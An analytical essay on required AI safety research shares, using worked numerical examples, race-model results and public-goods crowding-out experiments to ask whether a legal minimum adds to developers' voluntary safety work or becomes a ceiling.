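# Required AI safety research: does it add to voluntary effort or displace it?

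## What a required safety share is and what would count as additional

A required safety share is the minimum fraction of its compute or research budget that an AI developer must devote to safety research, whether by law or by agreement. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep them under human control. Capability research makes them more powerful. The idea concerns the few companies developing the most advanced AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

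In October 2026, California state senator Josh Becker proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). If the required share were 10 percent, a developer that spends 2 percent on safety would have to spend more, while one that spends 20 percent could halve its share and still comply, and its investors would know that. Whether the law produces safety work that nobody would otherwise have done, or sets a level that no developer exceeds, depends on how both companies respond.

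### The proposals and what they are percentages of

The best-known figure is one third. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than a dozen other academics called on companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. *Science* published the paper in 2024. Including "ethical use" makes this category broader than safety research alone, so part of the third could go to work that a stricter definition would exclude.

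*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, sets out a more detailed design. It was meant to slow the arrival of very capable systems while still letting companies earn money. As an example, the group suggested that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The group would start the minimum much lower, at perhaps 5 percent, so that little harm would result if all of it in effect went to capability work, and would raise it once it seemed to be producing safety progress. For a pilot, the group recommended 5 to 20 percent. All these numbers are tentative, and the group worked them out in most of a week.

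Bengio and his co-authors' one third of research funding is a good deal less than the AI Futures Project's 25 percent of all compute, because all compute includes the compute that serves customers. If 70 percent of compute goes to customers, only 30 percent is left for research of any kind, and safety's 25 percent would take up about 83 percent of that.

A percentage in a bill means little until the bill also defines the total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models how a developer divides its chips, starting with one that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Safety's 5 percent of all compute is about 9 percent of research compute. To raise safety to one third of research compute, the developer would have to give it about 18 percent of all compute.

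### The legal position

No law yet sets a safety share. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the broadest comparison and covers nine frameworks for frontier AI as they stood in June 2026. Six are US state bills, including the three that have become law (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315). The others are the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four duties recur throughout: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take measures against those risks. Meeting them costs money, so the laws may well raise safety spending, but none of the duties sets an amount that a developer must spend.

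Federal proposals follow the same pattern, and none of those described here is reported to include a minimum safety share. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the FRONTIER Act, which went to a House committee in July 2026, would have developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists other measures, including compulsory shutdown mechanisms and a ban on superintelligence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill circulated by Anthropic that covers testing, safety plans, public reports and outside evaluators. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the word "floor" for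 a minimum quality of safety practice, which a regulator would tighten over time and a developer could meet with either low or high spending.

That leaves Becker's bill, which is at an early stage, as the one known exception. KALW's report gives no percentage and is inconsistent about whether Becker is about to introduce the bill (the headline) or already has (the text). The headline is probably more accurate, since a day later Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, quoted a committee chair who promised a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session". Governor Gavin Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass a separate draft before he left office, but it concerns outside oversight and an emergency power to shut systems down, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

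Companies could also bind themselves to a share by agreement. In September 2026, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws asked the leading developers to negotiate an independently verified pact to pace development until safety research catches up. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave no figure in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* for how much safety research that would take.

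### Three developers and a floor of 10

Suppose three developers of equal size, A, B and C, each have a research budget of 100 units. Without a requirement, A spends 2 units on safety, B spends 6 and C spends 20, for a total of 28. A law then requires each developer to spend at least 10 percent of its research budget on safety.

A developer's *baseline* is what it would have spent on safety in the same period without the law. *Additionality* is real safety effort under the law minus the baseline. Developer A has to raise its safety spending by 8 units and developer B by 4. If developer C keeps spending 20, the total is 40 and the additionality is 12.

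C is a *high spender*, a company that was above the floor before the law set it, and the law doesn't require it to stay there. If C falls to 10, the total is 30 and the additionality is only 2. This is *crowding out*, a drop in voluntary effort that the requirement causes. (Economists use the same term when public money displaces private spending.) Crowding out is full when it cancels the whole gain and partial when it cancels some of it. Here it is partial, because C's drop of 10 units cancels most of the others' gain of 12. If C instead rises to 24, perhaps because its rivals can no longer save money by neglecting safety, the requirement has caused *crowding in*, a rise in voluntary effort, and the additionality is 16.

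So far A and B have done honest work. They might instead practise *relabelling*, which means reporting existing or unrelated work as qualifying work, so the reported share rises without any increase in real effort. A might, for example, count as "safety" the team that keeps its customer-service product from crashing. Suppose that 3 units of the 12-unit rise are relabelled work, and that C has come down to 10. Reported effort has then risen by 2, while real effort has fallen by 1.

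| | A | B | C | Reported total | Real total | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 2 | 6 | 20 | 28 | 28 | |
| Floor of 10, C stays at 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 | +12 |
| Floor of 10, C falls to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | +2 |
| C falls to 10 and a quarter of the rise is relabelled work (reported figures for A and B) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 27 | −1 |

A short formula covers all of these cases except crowding in. Let L be the total by which the floor lifts the developers below it, and E the total by which the others exceed it. Let r be the fraction of the lift that consists of relabelled work, and d the fraction of the excess that high spenders give up. Then

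real gain = (1 − r)L − dE.

The lift L is 12 and C's excess E is 10. If C gives up its whole excess, the gain disappears once relabelling passes one sixth of the lift. If relabelling is a quarter of the lift, C can fall to 11 before the gain is gone. Relabelling alone or C's cutback alone would leave some benefit, unless relabelling is total. Together they can make the law a net loss even while every published figure improves.

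A higher floor leaves less voluntary effort to crowd out. If all three developers end up exactly at the floor with no relabelling, the total rises only when the floor is above their average baseline. In the example the average is 9.3, so a floor of 10 would raise the total slightly. A floor of 5 would lift only A, by 3 units, and put 16 units of voluntary effort at B and C at risk, so at worst the total would fall by 13. A floor of one third would be above all three baselines and leave no voluntary excess to crowd out, though relabelling, evasion or spending on useless work could still undermine it. A low floor is cheaper to comply with and easier to pass, but it is also the most exposed to the ceiling objection.

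All of this assumes that the baseline is known, but nobody can observe it once a law is in force. Last year's spending is a poor substitute. If B would have risen from 6 to 9 anyway, the law added 1 unit at B, not 4. If C was running short of money and would have cut to 12 anyway, its fall to 10 means the law removed 2 units, not 10. Even spending from before the law may mislead, since a developer that expects a bill could raise its spending to show that the bill is unnecessary, or delay an increase until it knows which work will count.

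### Why a share differs from an amount

Frontier compute is growing fast, so a constant safety share yields more safety compute over time. Gan writes installed compute at month t as K(t) = e^(Gt), where G is the growth rate, so a developer with a safety share s has s × K(t) of safety compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so the amount in a 5 percent safety share also doubles, without anyone deciding to do more.

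This means C can retreat without reducing the amount of safety research it does. Suppose the law measures compute, and C has 100 units, with 20 on safety. Six months later it has 200 units, and it lets its safety share fall from 20 percent to 10. C still uses 20 units for safety research and could truthfully say that it has cut nothing. But the baseline would by then have reached 40 units, so C is doing only half that amount. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent avoided this ambiguity, but only by referring to the compute the company had secured up to that date, so the pledge did not grow with later purchases.

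Whether the amount or the share of safety research matters more depends on the problems it has to solve. If the list of problems is fixed, the amount matters more, and a shrinking share of a fast-growing total might still be enough to solve them. If every more powerful model brings new problems, safety research has to keep pace with capability research, and the share is the better measure. Gan's model assumes an extreme version of the second view, in which safety learning depends only on the share of compute. Nobody has established that this is true of actual safety research.

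A developer can also meet a required share by shrinking the total budget it is measured against. B, which spends 6 of its 100 units on safety research, can reach 10 percent by adding 4 units of safety research or by cutting its counted budget to 60. Cutting the budget adds no safety research. B might actually give up 40 units of capability research, or it might make the cut only on paper by booking its training runs under a product division or partner company that the law does not cover.

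People who want AI development to slow down would welcome the real cut. The AI Futures Project notes that a high enough safety minimum would slow the frontier by itself. But a slower frontier is a different benefit from more safety research, and B's cut scores zero on additionality as defined here. The two benefits often arrive together, because chips used for safety must be taken from other uses. In Gan's model the three shares sum to one, so each extra point for safety comes from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, each new capability arrives on the same date as before, with more safety work done by then. If it comes from capability research, the frontier also slows.

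If total compute includes what a developer uses to serve customers, its safety share also depends on its sales. A developer whose sales double needs more safety compute to keep the same share, even if its research has not changed. If it loses half its customers instead, its share rises without any additional safety work. A legislature could avoid these problems by setting an absolute minimum, which the AI Futures Project lists as an option alongside percentages. An absolute minimum has no denominator to manipulate, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as compute grows. If compute doubles in six months, an amount equal to 10 percent of the total today will be 5 percent by then.

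### Additional inputs and additional results

A required share applies to inputs, meaning money, compute and staff time, because an auditor has some hope of counting them. The results people want are dangers found in time, methods that keep models under control and, in the end, less harm. The three-developer example also counts inputs, so its totals could overstate or understate these results.

If C drops by 10 units while A and B together rise by 12, total inputs grow by 2, but results could still get worse. C's lost units may have belonged to an experienced team working on hard problems, while A's new ones may go to people hired in a hurry to satisfy a regulator. On the other hand, A's first few units might fund basic tests it had never run, while C's last few went into refinements. And if the greatest danger comes from the least careful developer, 8 more units at A could be worth more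 than 10 at C, particularly where the work protects only the models of the company that does it. Spending figures alone can't settle which of these is right.

It also matters whether the floor is set in compute or money. The AI Futures Project observes that some lines of safety research need large amounts of compute, which implies that others do not. A team with plenty of chips but few good ideas to test will gain little from a higher compute floor, and such a floor gives developers a reason to favour whatever work uses the most chips. A spending floor leaves developers more freedom, since they can meet it by paying salaries.

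Estimating how safety inputs affect results requires a model, and the models rest on judgment. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer diverts compute from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months relative to what customers keep, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones. The reasoning about timing applies more widely. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that comes afterwards, so two developers with the same average safety share can end up with different levels of risk. Gan also finds that extra safety compute achieves relatively little where much safety progress would happen without dedicated compute, so the baseline problem affects results as well as inputs.

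Safety research can also speed up AI capabilities, because methods for understanding or steering a model often help to improve it. When the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of its 70 and 25 percent minimums, it assumed that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capability research. The two minimums leave only 5 percent for capability research, so under that assumption the effective compute for capability research would double.

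A required safety share might add research by making developers who do little do more, while those who already do more keep their own reasons to continue. Or the required minimum might become the most that developers do, because competition pulls high spenders down to it while low spenders reach it largely on paper. Which outcome is more likely depends on three factors. The first is the baseline, or whether developers left alone would sustain or increase their safety work. The second is d, the fraction of their spending above the minimum that high spenders would give up. No one has yet tried a safety share, so the evidence on d has to come from legal minimums and research subsidies in other fields. The third is r, which depends on whether anyone can tell new safety research from relabeled old work.

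## The case that a required share adds safety research

A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. If it publishes a way to detect when a model is concealing an ability, its rivals can use the method for free, and people who have never been its customers are slightly safer. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders a positive externality. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a piece for ARI, Haykel cites this externality to explain why developers invest far more in making models capable and saleable than in security and responsible development.

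### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose three developers can each fund a safety research project that costs 1 unit. Once published, each project is worth half a unit to every developer and 1 unit to the public. The total benefit is 2.5 units, but the developer that funds the project gets only 0.5, so no developer funds one voluntarily. If a law requires each developer to fund one project, each spends 1 unit and gets 1.5 back from the three projects. All three developers are better off, and the public gains 3 units.

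The developers' gain depends on publication. If each keeps its findings secret, it puts in 1 unit and gets back 0.5. The AI Futures Project wants developers to publish their compulsory safety work for a different reason, which is to discourage them from using the compute for capability research. A developer that did so would supply all the compute and share the results with all its competitors. But the same is true of a developer that does honest safety research, so it has little commercial reason to volunteer a quarter of its compute on those terms.

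A catastrophe at one AI company can also harm the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that all lose their stakes if a catastrophe starts at any one of them. In the model, each company considers only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry, and none of what the public would lose.

Some safety work is profitable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It argues that companies neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks, citing evidence that includes reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The externality argument therefore justifies a required share for catastrophic-risk research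 much better than one that also counts any work that makes a product dependable.

The argument can also support remedies other than a legal minimum. Haykel uses it to support a voluntary tax credit of 25 percent. But developers can decline a credit, so it has to outweigh what a developer can gain by neglecting safety while its rivals do not, and in a race that gain may be large.

### Why two developers both cut

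Rivalry can push safety effort down even where no findings spill over. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that an advantage for the first to market can induce firms to deploy too early, and that this is more likely the more their technologies have in common. (Firms may also do the reverse and hold back, to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.)

Suppose two developers each choose between a high safety budget and a low one. The table shows one developer's payoff, counting everything it cares about: revenue, its lead over the other developer, and its own exposure to a disaster.

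| | Rival spends high | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends high | 6 | 1 |
| Developer cuts | 8 | 3 |

Cutting raises the developer's payoff from 6 to 8 if the rival spends high, and from 1 to 3 if the rival also cuts. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both cut and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if neither cut.

If the law requires both developers to spend at least the high budget, the only possible outcome is the one in which both get 6. Neither developer has to become more public-spirited. Each would still prefer to be the only one to cut its budget, but the law prevents both from cutting. Since 6 is better than 3, both have a selfish reason to support the law.

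The law does need enforcement. Cutting is worth 2 more in either column, so an expected penalty above 2 would deter it. If auditors catch only half of offenders, the fine has to exceed 4.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If a developer that cut alone got 5 instead of 8, neither would want to cut first, and a mutual promise might hold without any law. Developers may also not prefer mutual caution at all. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams divide a market benefit in each round in proportion to their speed, and the safe choice costs money. Suppose the benefit is 12, an unsafe team moves twice as fast as a safe one, and precautions cost 1. A lone unsafe team then earns 8 against the safe team's 3. Two unsafe teams earn 6 each, while two safe teams earn only 5 each, because they split the benefit equally and pay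 for precautions. These teams would want a common rule only if they expected to suffer from a disaster. A developer that thinks the danger is negligible will treat a required minimum as a cost to minimise.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a player's unsafe choice in the next, while the player's own previous choice by itself predicted very little. This suggests that players respond to their rivals. If companies do the same, requiring one of them to act safely would make the others safer too, which would be crowding in. It is far from certain that they do, since the players had no investors or products. But Anthropic did cite its competitors when it explained why it dropped a safety guarantee. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark quotes the company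 as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### When one developer's caution spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning.

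According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, if one firm in this model can credibly commit to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A legal minimum would commit every firm at once, and more credibly than a press release would. This would also explain why a company might sincerely lobby for a rule that it does not follow on its own.

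Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach less comfortable results. Each developer in their model buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

performance p = B × (performance compute)^β

safety s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how strongly they respond to compute. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, if any developer causes a disaster, no one gets the prize and each developer also bears a loss of its own.

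Jensen and colleagues did not model a required share, but their equations can be used to estimate its effect. If α and β are 0.5, as in one of their examples, and θ is 1, a developer that raises safety's share of its compute from 5 to 10 percent, without changing the total, improves its odds of avoiding disaster by about 45 percent. If the developer instead keeps the share constant and doubles its total compute, the odds improve by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. They fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5, because the extra safety compute doesn't make up for the system becoming harder to secure. A fixed share therefore keeps the odds from falling as compute grows only if θ is no greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

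They also found cases in which supporting a careful developer makes its rival more reckless. Suppose a government subsidises compute for the developer that expects to lose more from a disaster. The other may put less effort into safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset that reduction. In many of the settings they tried, subsidising the less careful developer produced more safety. These are numerical results at selected parameter values, not proofs.

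The two models disagree less than they seem to. Whether one developer's safety spending raises or lowers its rival's depends largely on whether the developer gives up speed to pay for it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that commits to safety does give up speed, so its rival is under less pressure and can be more cautious. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a subsidised developer can afford both more safety and more performance, so its rival may be under more pressure. The rival also has further to catch up if the safety work itself improves performance. A required minimum that binds both developers at least limits how far either can cut safety spending.

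How rivals respond when one company slows down also depends on the number of companies and the size of the prize. In Gan's race model, safety's share of compute is fixed and each company chooses how much to put into capability research. When one company slows slightly, each rival's chance of winning goes up. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution, but with several contestants an extra month's lead may also gain it more than before, which favours speed. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving company is worth without it, where N is the number of companies. With two companies, this is always true. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

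In Gan's three-company case, a large cut by one company does only slightly better than a small one. If one company cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to almost nothing, its rivals go from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three make the same cut, the probability falls to 6 percent. One company acting alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. The rule in this case limits speed rather than requiring a share for safety research, but the result gives some idea of how little a voluntary programme may accomplish when rivals are not bound by it.

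Researchers disagree on whether weak rules help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes an earlier model in which weak safety regulation backfires. That model has one AI provider and one firm that uses its product. The paper's own model adds competition and bargaining among the firms that buy from the provider, and in it weak regulation does not backfire.

### Where the extra compute comes from

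In Gan's other model, introduced earlier, a regulator controls how a single developer divides its resources. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. With the starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, the modeled period lasts 18 months and the probability that people lose control of AI is 75 percent.

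In Gan's model, danger comes partly from each month spent operating a powerful system and partly from each increase in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

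The extra compute for safety research can come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows the development of more capable systems. This gives safety knowledge more time to build before each more dangerous system arrives, though people also live with each system for longer. At a safety share of 14.8 percent, moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research removes about 25 percent more danger than moving it from serving customers.

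Taking safety compute from capability research may also hurt customers more than taking it from customer service. Slower research delays better models, and it delays the day when capability research is finished and its half of the compute becomes available. Each month of delay withholds a large improvement in service if those chips can serve customers at once, but a much smaller one if they can't because they are in data centres built for training. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent. If a developer could use more than that share of its compute for customers after finishing capability research, taking the next unit of safety compute from customers now hurts them less. Below that share, taking it from capability research hurts them less.

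The threshold varies considerably with the assumptions. A developer that starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in capability research gives up less by taking compute from research than from customers, regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and internal work. The choice of source also affects the race between developers, because a developer that takes compute from customers still reaches new capabilities on the same dates and so doesn't ease the pressure on its rivals.

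Gan gets the fall from 75 to 51 percent when customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months and the developer uses the compute according to the best schedule found.

| Safety share | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7 percent |
| 25.8 percent early on, then 5 | 52.1 percent |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5 | 51 percent |

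A law that set a constant minimum of 14.8 percent would result in the 57.7, not the 51. It would also forbid the better schedules, since both end at 5 percent. To get the full benefit, a legislature would have to set the minimum very high at first and then lower it, which is the opposite of the AI Futures Project's plan to start low. The plans differ because Gan assumes that the compute goes to safety, while the AI Futures Project wants to find out first whether it does.

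The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the 75 percent to 40, another figure from that example. The size of the improvement therefore partly reflects a built-in assumption that safety research is highly productive. The model's contribution is to compare ways to use the compute under that assumption.

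The improvement also requires that the developer cannot relabel other work as safety, and that nobody offsets the extra safety by going faster. Gan's race model allows a rough check on the second condition. Raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent makes safety learning 1.5 times as fast. If capability research stays at 50 percent, this lowers the risk from 75 to 51.1 percent. But when companies are free to respond, they each raise capability research to 78 percent because speed has become less dangerous, and the risk ends up at 59.1 percent. Their response cancels about a third of the improvement, even though they don't cut safety research.

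That third may be too pessimistic, because the race model leaves out the revenue that real companies would lose by abandoning their customers. Even in that model, a common floor lowers risk from 75 percent to 67.5 percent if the required share is 10 percent, and to 53.6 percent if it is 25 percent.

### The developer that is already above the floor

A floor of 10 percent doesn't require C to spend more, because C already spends 20 percent. If the best safety research happens at C, the law may only bring A and B up to a level that C passed long ago. The two-developer game doesn't show this problem because both developers start low.

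Proponents reply that a floor also protects C from being undercut. Before the law, A can put 18 units more than C into capabilities and customers, and afterwards only 10. Suppose C's investors will tolerate a gap of at most 12 units between C and the rival that puts the least into safety research. C would soon have to drop from 20 units to 14 without the law, but can stay at 20 with it. C's baseline is therefore 14, so the law preserves 6 units at C even though it requires nothing new of the company, and the additionality across the three developers is 18 rather than 12.

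A low floor offers less protection. If the minimum were 5, A would rise only to 5, and C would have to fall only to 17 to cancel that increase. At any level, relief from undercutting keeps C's spending up only if competition threatened it. A developer that spends 20 while a rival spends 2 must have some reason of its own, and the reply depends on the assumption that this reason survives the law.

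## The case that the floor becomes a ceiling

Developer C may spend its 20 units on safety because it wants a reputation for being careful, because it wants a certain amount of safety research to exist no matter who does it, or because its founders and staff believe in the work and want to do it themselves. A legal minimum can weaken any of these reasons. It can also give C a new reason to spend less, if C expects lawmakers to raise the minimum once they see how much it can afford. These effects would reduce C's spending by different amounts, and in some circumstances they would increase it.

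### Spending as a signal of care

Customers, job applicants and regulators can't easily tell how careful a developer is, but they may know what it spends on safety. High spending convinces them only if a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy. Economists call this kind of spending a signal.

Suppose, leaving B aside, that a reputation for care is worth 18 units a year to any developer that has it. A spends 2 units on basic tests. To pass for careful, it would have to spend 20, as C does. The extra 18 would cancel out the benefit, so 20 is just enough to set C apart. C is willing to spend that much because it also values the research itself, which makes the net cost of each unit lower for C than for A.

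Under a floor of 10, A has to spend 10 units whatever its reputation, and the first 10 units of C's budget show only that C obeys the law. If the reputation is still worth 18, A would now spend up to 28 to get it, so C has to spend 28 to keep A from matching it. The law then raises C's spending by 8 units, as much as it raises A's.

But the law may also make the reputation less valuable. Customers look for a careful developer partly because they are afraid of getting a careless one, and under the law even the most careless spends 10. If the reputation is then worth only 6, C can set itself apart by spending 16. If customers think any company that complies is safe enough, the reputation is worth nothing and C has no reason to signal. In this example C spends the floor plus the value of the reputation, so it cuts back if that value falls by more than the 8 units the law adds to A's spending.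 A floor of 5 would add only 3 units, so C would cut back if the value fell by more than 3. C's spending therefore falls most when the floor is low and the public takes compliance as proof of responsibility.

A high floor may also keep C from standing out. Suppose the reputation is still worth the full 18, but C can't go above 24 without falling behind in the race. With the floor at 10, A could match 24 by adding 14 units, and would gain 18. C's extra spending would then no longer distinguish it from A, and C might return to the floor.

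Whether the floor weakens a developer's signal depends largely on what outsiders can see. If a regulator announces only who has complied, a developer at 10 looks the same as one at 20. Under a law with public, verified figures, such as Becker's bill, a 20 might impress people more than the unaudited claim C could make before. The floor is also more likely to weaken signals to customers than to recruits. A researcher choosing between employers can read their papers, talk to their staff and notice that C's safety team is shrinking, while a company buying a chatbot may just ask for a certificate.

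A developer that spends heavily on safety research to show lawmakers that no law is needed loses that motive when one passes, although it may then want to show that no stricter law is needed. There is no evidence yet on how these incentives would work in AI. The nearest real test is India's legal minimum for corporate social spending.

### When rivals' research replaces C's own

Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, because everyone can use it regardless of who paid for it. If a developer cares only that the research exists, it has a reason to do less of it when the law requires its rivals to do some.

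The most extreme case can be shown with new numbers and only two developers. A spends 10 units on safety research and B spends 20, because B wants the total to be exactly 30. A law then makes A spend 18. B now needs to spend only 12 to reach that total, so it cuts 8 units. The total stays at 30, so the law's additionality is zero, even though both developers have obeyed it and neither has relabelled anything.

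B can fully offset A's increase only if its own legal minimum is 12 units or less. If both developers have research budgets of 100, the 18 percent floor raises A to 18 but lets B cut only to 18, so the total rises to 36. If B's budget were 60, its minimum would be 10.8, which is low enough for a complete offset. A floor that applies to every developer therefore limits substitution in a way that a subsidy to A would not.

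The example relies on the neutrality result, which Peter Warr established in 1983 and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended. Moving a small amount of wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total supply of a public good unchanged, because the one who loses money gives less and the one who gains it gives more. Larger transfers can change who contributes at all, and then the total changes too. The same logic applies to a tax. If the government takes 5 units from B and spends them on research, B voluntarily gives 5 units less, so B's remaining wealth and total research spending are both unchanged.

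Unlike with these transfers, only B can undo the increase under a required share, because A would like to go back to 10 but the law won't let it. B undoes all of it only if its target is fixed. More plausibly, B would treat A's extra 8 units like a windfall, since it now has to fund less of the research it wants. If B puts 20 percent of any windfall into more safety research, it cuts its own research by only 6.4 units, and the total rises to 31.6.

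This kind of substitution can't by itself reduce the total, because B cuts only as much as it thinks A has added. But the total can fall if A relabels old work as new and B doesn't notice. If half of A's extra 8 units are relabelled, B still drops to 12 while A's real effort is only 14, so the total is 26, which is less than before the law. If B knows that A's new work is worthless, it has no reason to cut.

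### How much people substitute in practice

The neutrality result assumes that contributors don't mind who contributes. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, considered its predictions extreme and implausible, including that government provision completely crowds out private giving. He proposed that people also get some satisfaction, a "warm glow", from the act of giving, so someone else's gift doesn't fully replace their own and crowding out is incomplete. Founders who want their own company to solve the safety problem, not just to see it solved, would likewise not treat other companies' research as a full replacement for their own.

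Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the theory with 108 economics students. They played in groups of three, and each player could put up to seven tokens per round into a fund that benefited the whole group. Andreoni set the payoffs so that players who cared only about their own money would each put in three tokens and get 61 cents. If all three put in six, they would each get 109 cents, but each would then be tempted to put in less.

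Some groups faced a tax that automatically put two tokens from each player into the fund, and the players chose how many to add. Players who cared only about their own money would have added one token instead of three, leaving their total contribution unchanged. Instead, the average contribution, including the tax, rose from 2.78 tokens to 3.35. Players cut their voluntary contributions by 1.43 tokens, which offset 71.5 percent of the two-token tax. Each group stayed together for four rounds, and in the last round the offset was 84 percent.

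Andreoni also ran a version closer to a required safety share. Instead of taking a tax, he told 18 players they had to put in at least two tokens. Their average was also 3.35.

The crowding-out rate of 71.5 percent compares the result with a case in which everybody adds the two taxed tokens to what they would have given anyway. A floor doesn't require people who are already above it to give more, so this rate doesn't measure whether a floor becomes a ceiling. The ceiling argument depends on high contributors giving less, and Andreoni's figures for the tax groups show that they didn't.

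| Tokens put in, including any tax | Share of choices without the tax | Share of choices with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 40 percent | 37 percent |
| 3 | 34 percent | 24 percent |
| 4 or more | 26 percent | 39 percent |

If the two-token minimum had only raised the contributions of players who would have put in zero or one, the average would have risen by about 0.25. It rose by 0.57, and most of the difference came from additional high contributions. By the definitions used for the three developers, this is crowding in. Andreoni suggests that players like to be generous but don't like others to take advantage of them, and the tax guaranteed that everyone else would put in at least two tokens. This is much the same as the argument that a floor protects C from being undercut, although the experiment had no investors and no race.

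Later experiments gave less support to the warm-glow explanation. In *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation*, Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that an imposed tax crowded out voluntary contributions almost completely. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* describes an experiment with two levels of compulsory contribution and new groups in every round. The results were consistent with complete crowding out in two of its three comparisons. In the third, which was most like Andreoni's, crowding out was again incomplete.

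Estimates from outside the laboratory are much lower. Andreoni cites studies of charitable giving in which public money displaced private donations worth between 5 and 28 percent of its value. He says his experiment deliberately left out sympathy, peer pressure and attachment to a cause, all of which may keep real donors giving. Some of these influences also affect a developer's safety budget, but so does commercial pressure, which charitable donors don't face. Neither the laboratory estimates nor the field estimates can be applied directly to AI companies.

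Rivals' safety work also can't replace all of C's. A test of A's model can't show whether C's model is safe, and C has its own reasons to avoid a disaster with its product. Suppose C spends 12 of its 20 units on testing and securing its own models and 8 on research that anyone can use. More work at A and B can replace only the 8, so even if C cut all of that research, it would still spend 12 units, which is above the floor.

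Publishing findings strengthens the case for a required share, but it also makes it easier for developer C to rely on the work of developers A and B. If each developer kept its findings secret, C would have less reason to cut back, but the industry would pay for the same experiments three times.

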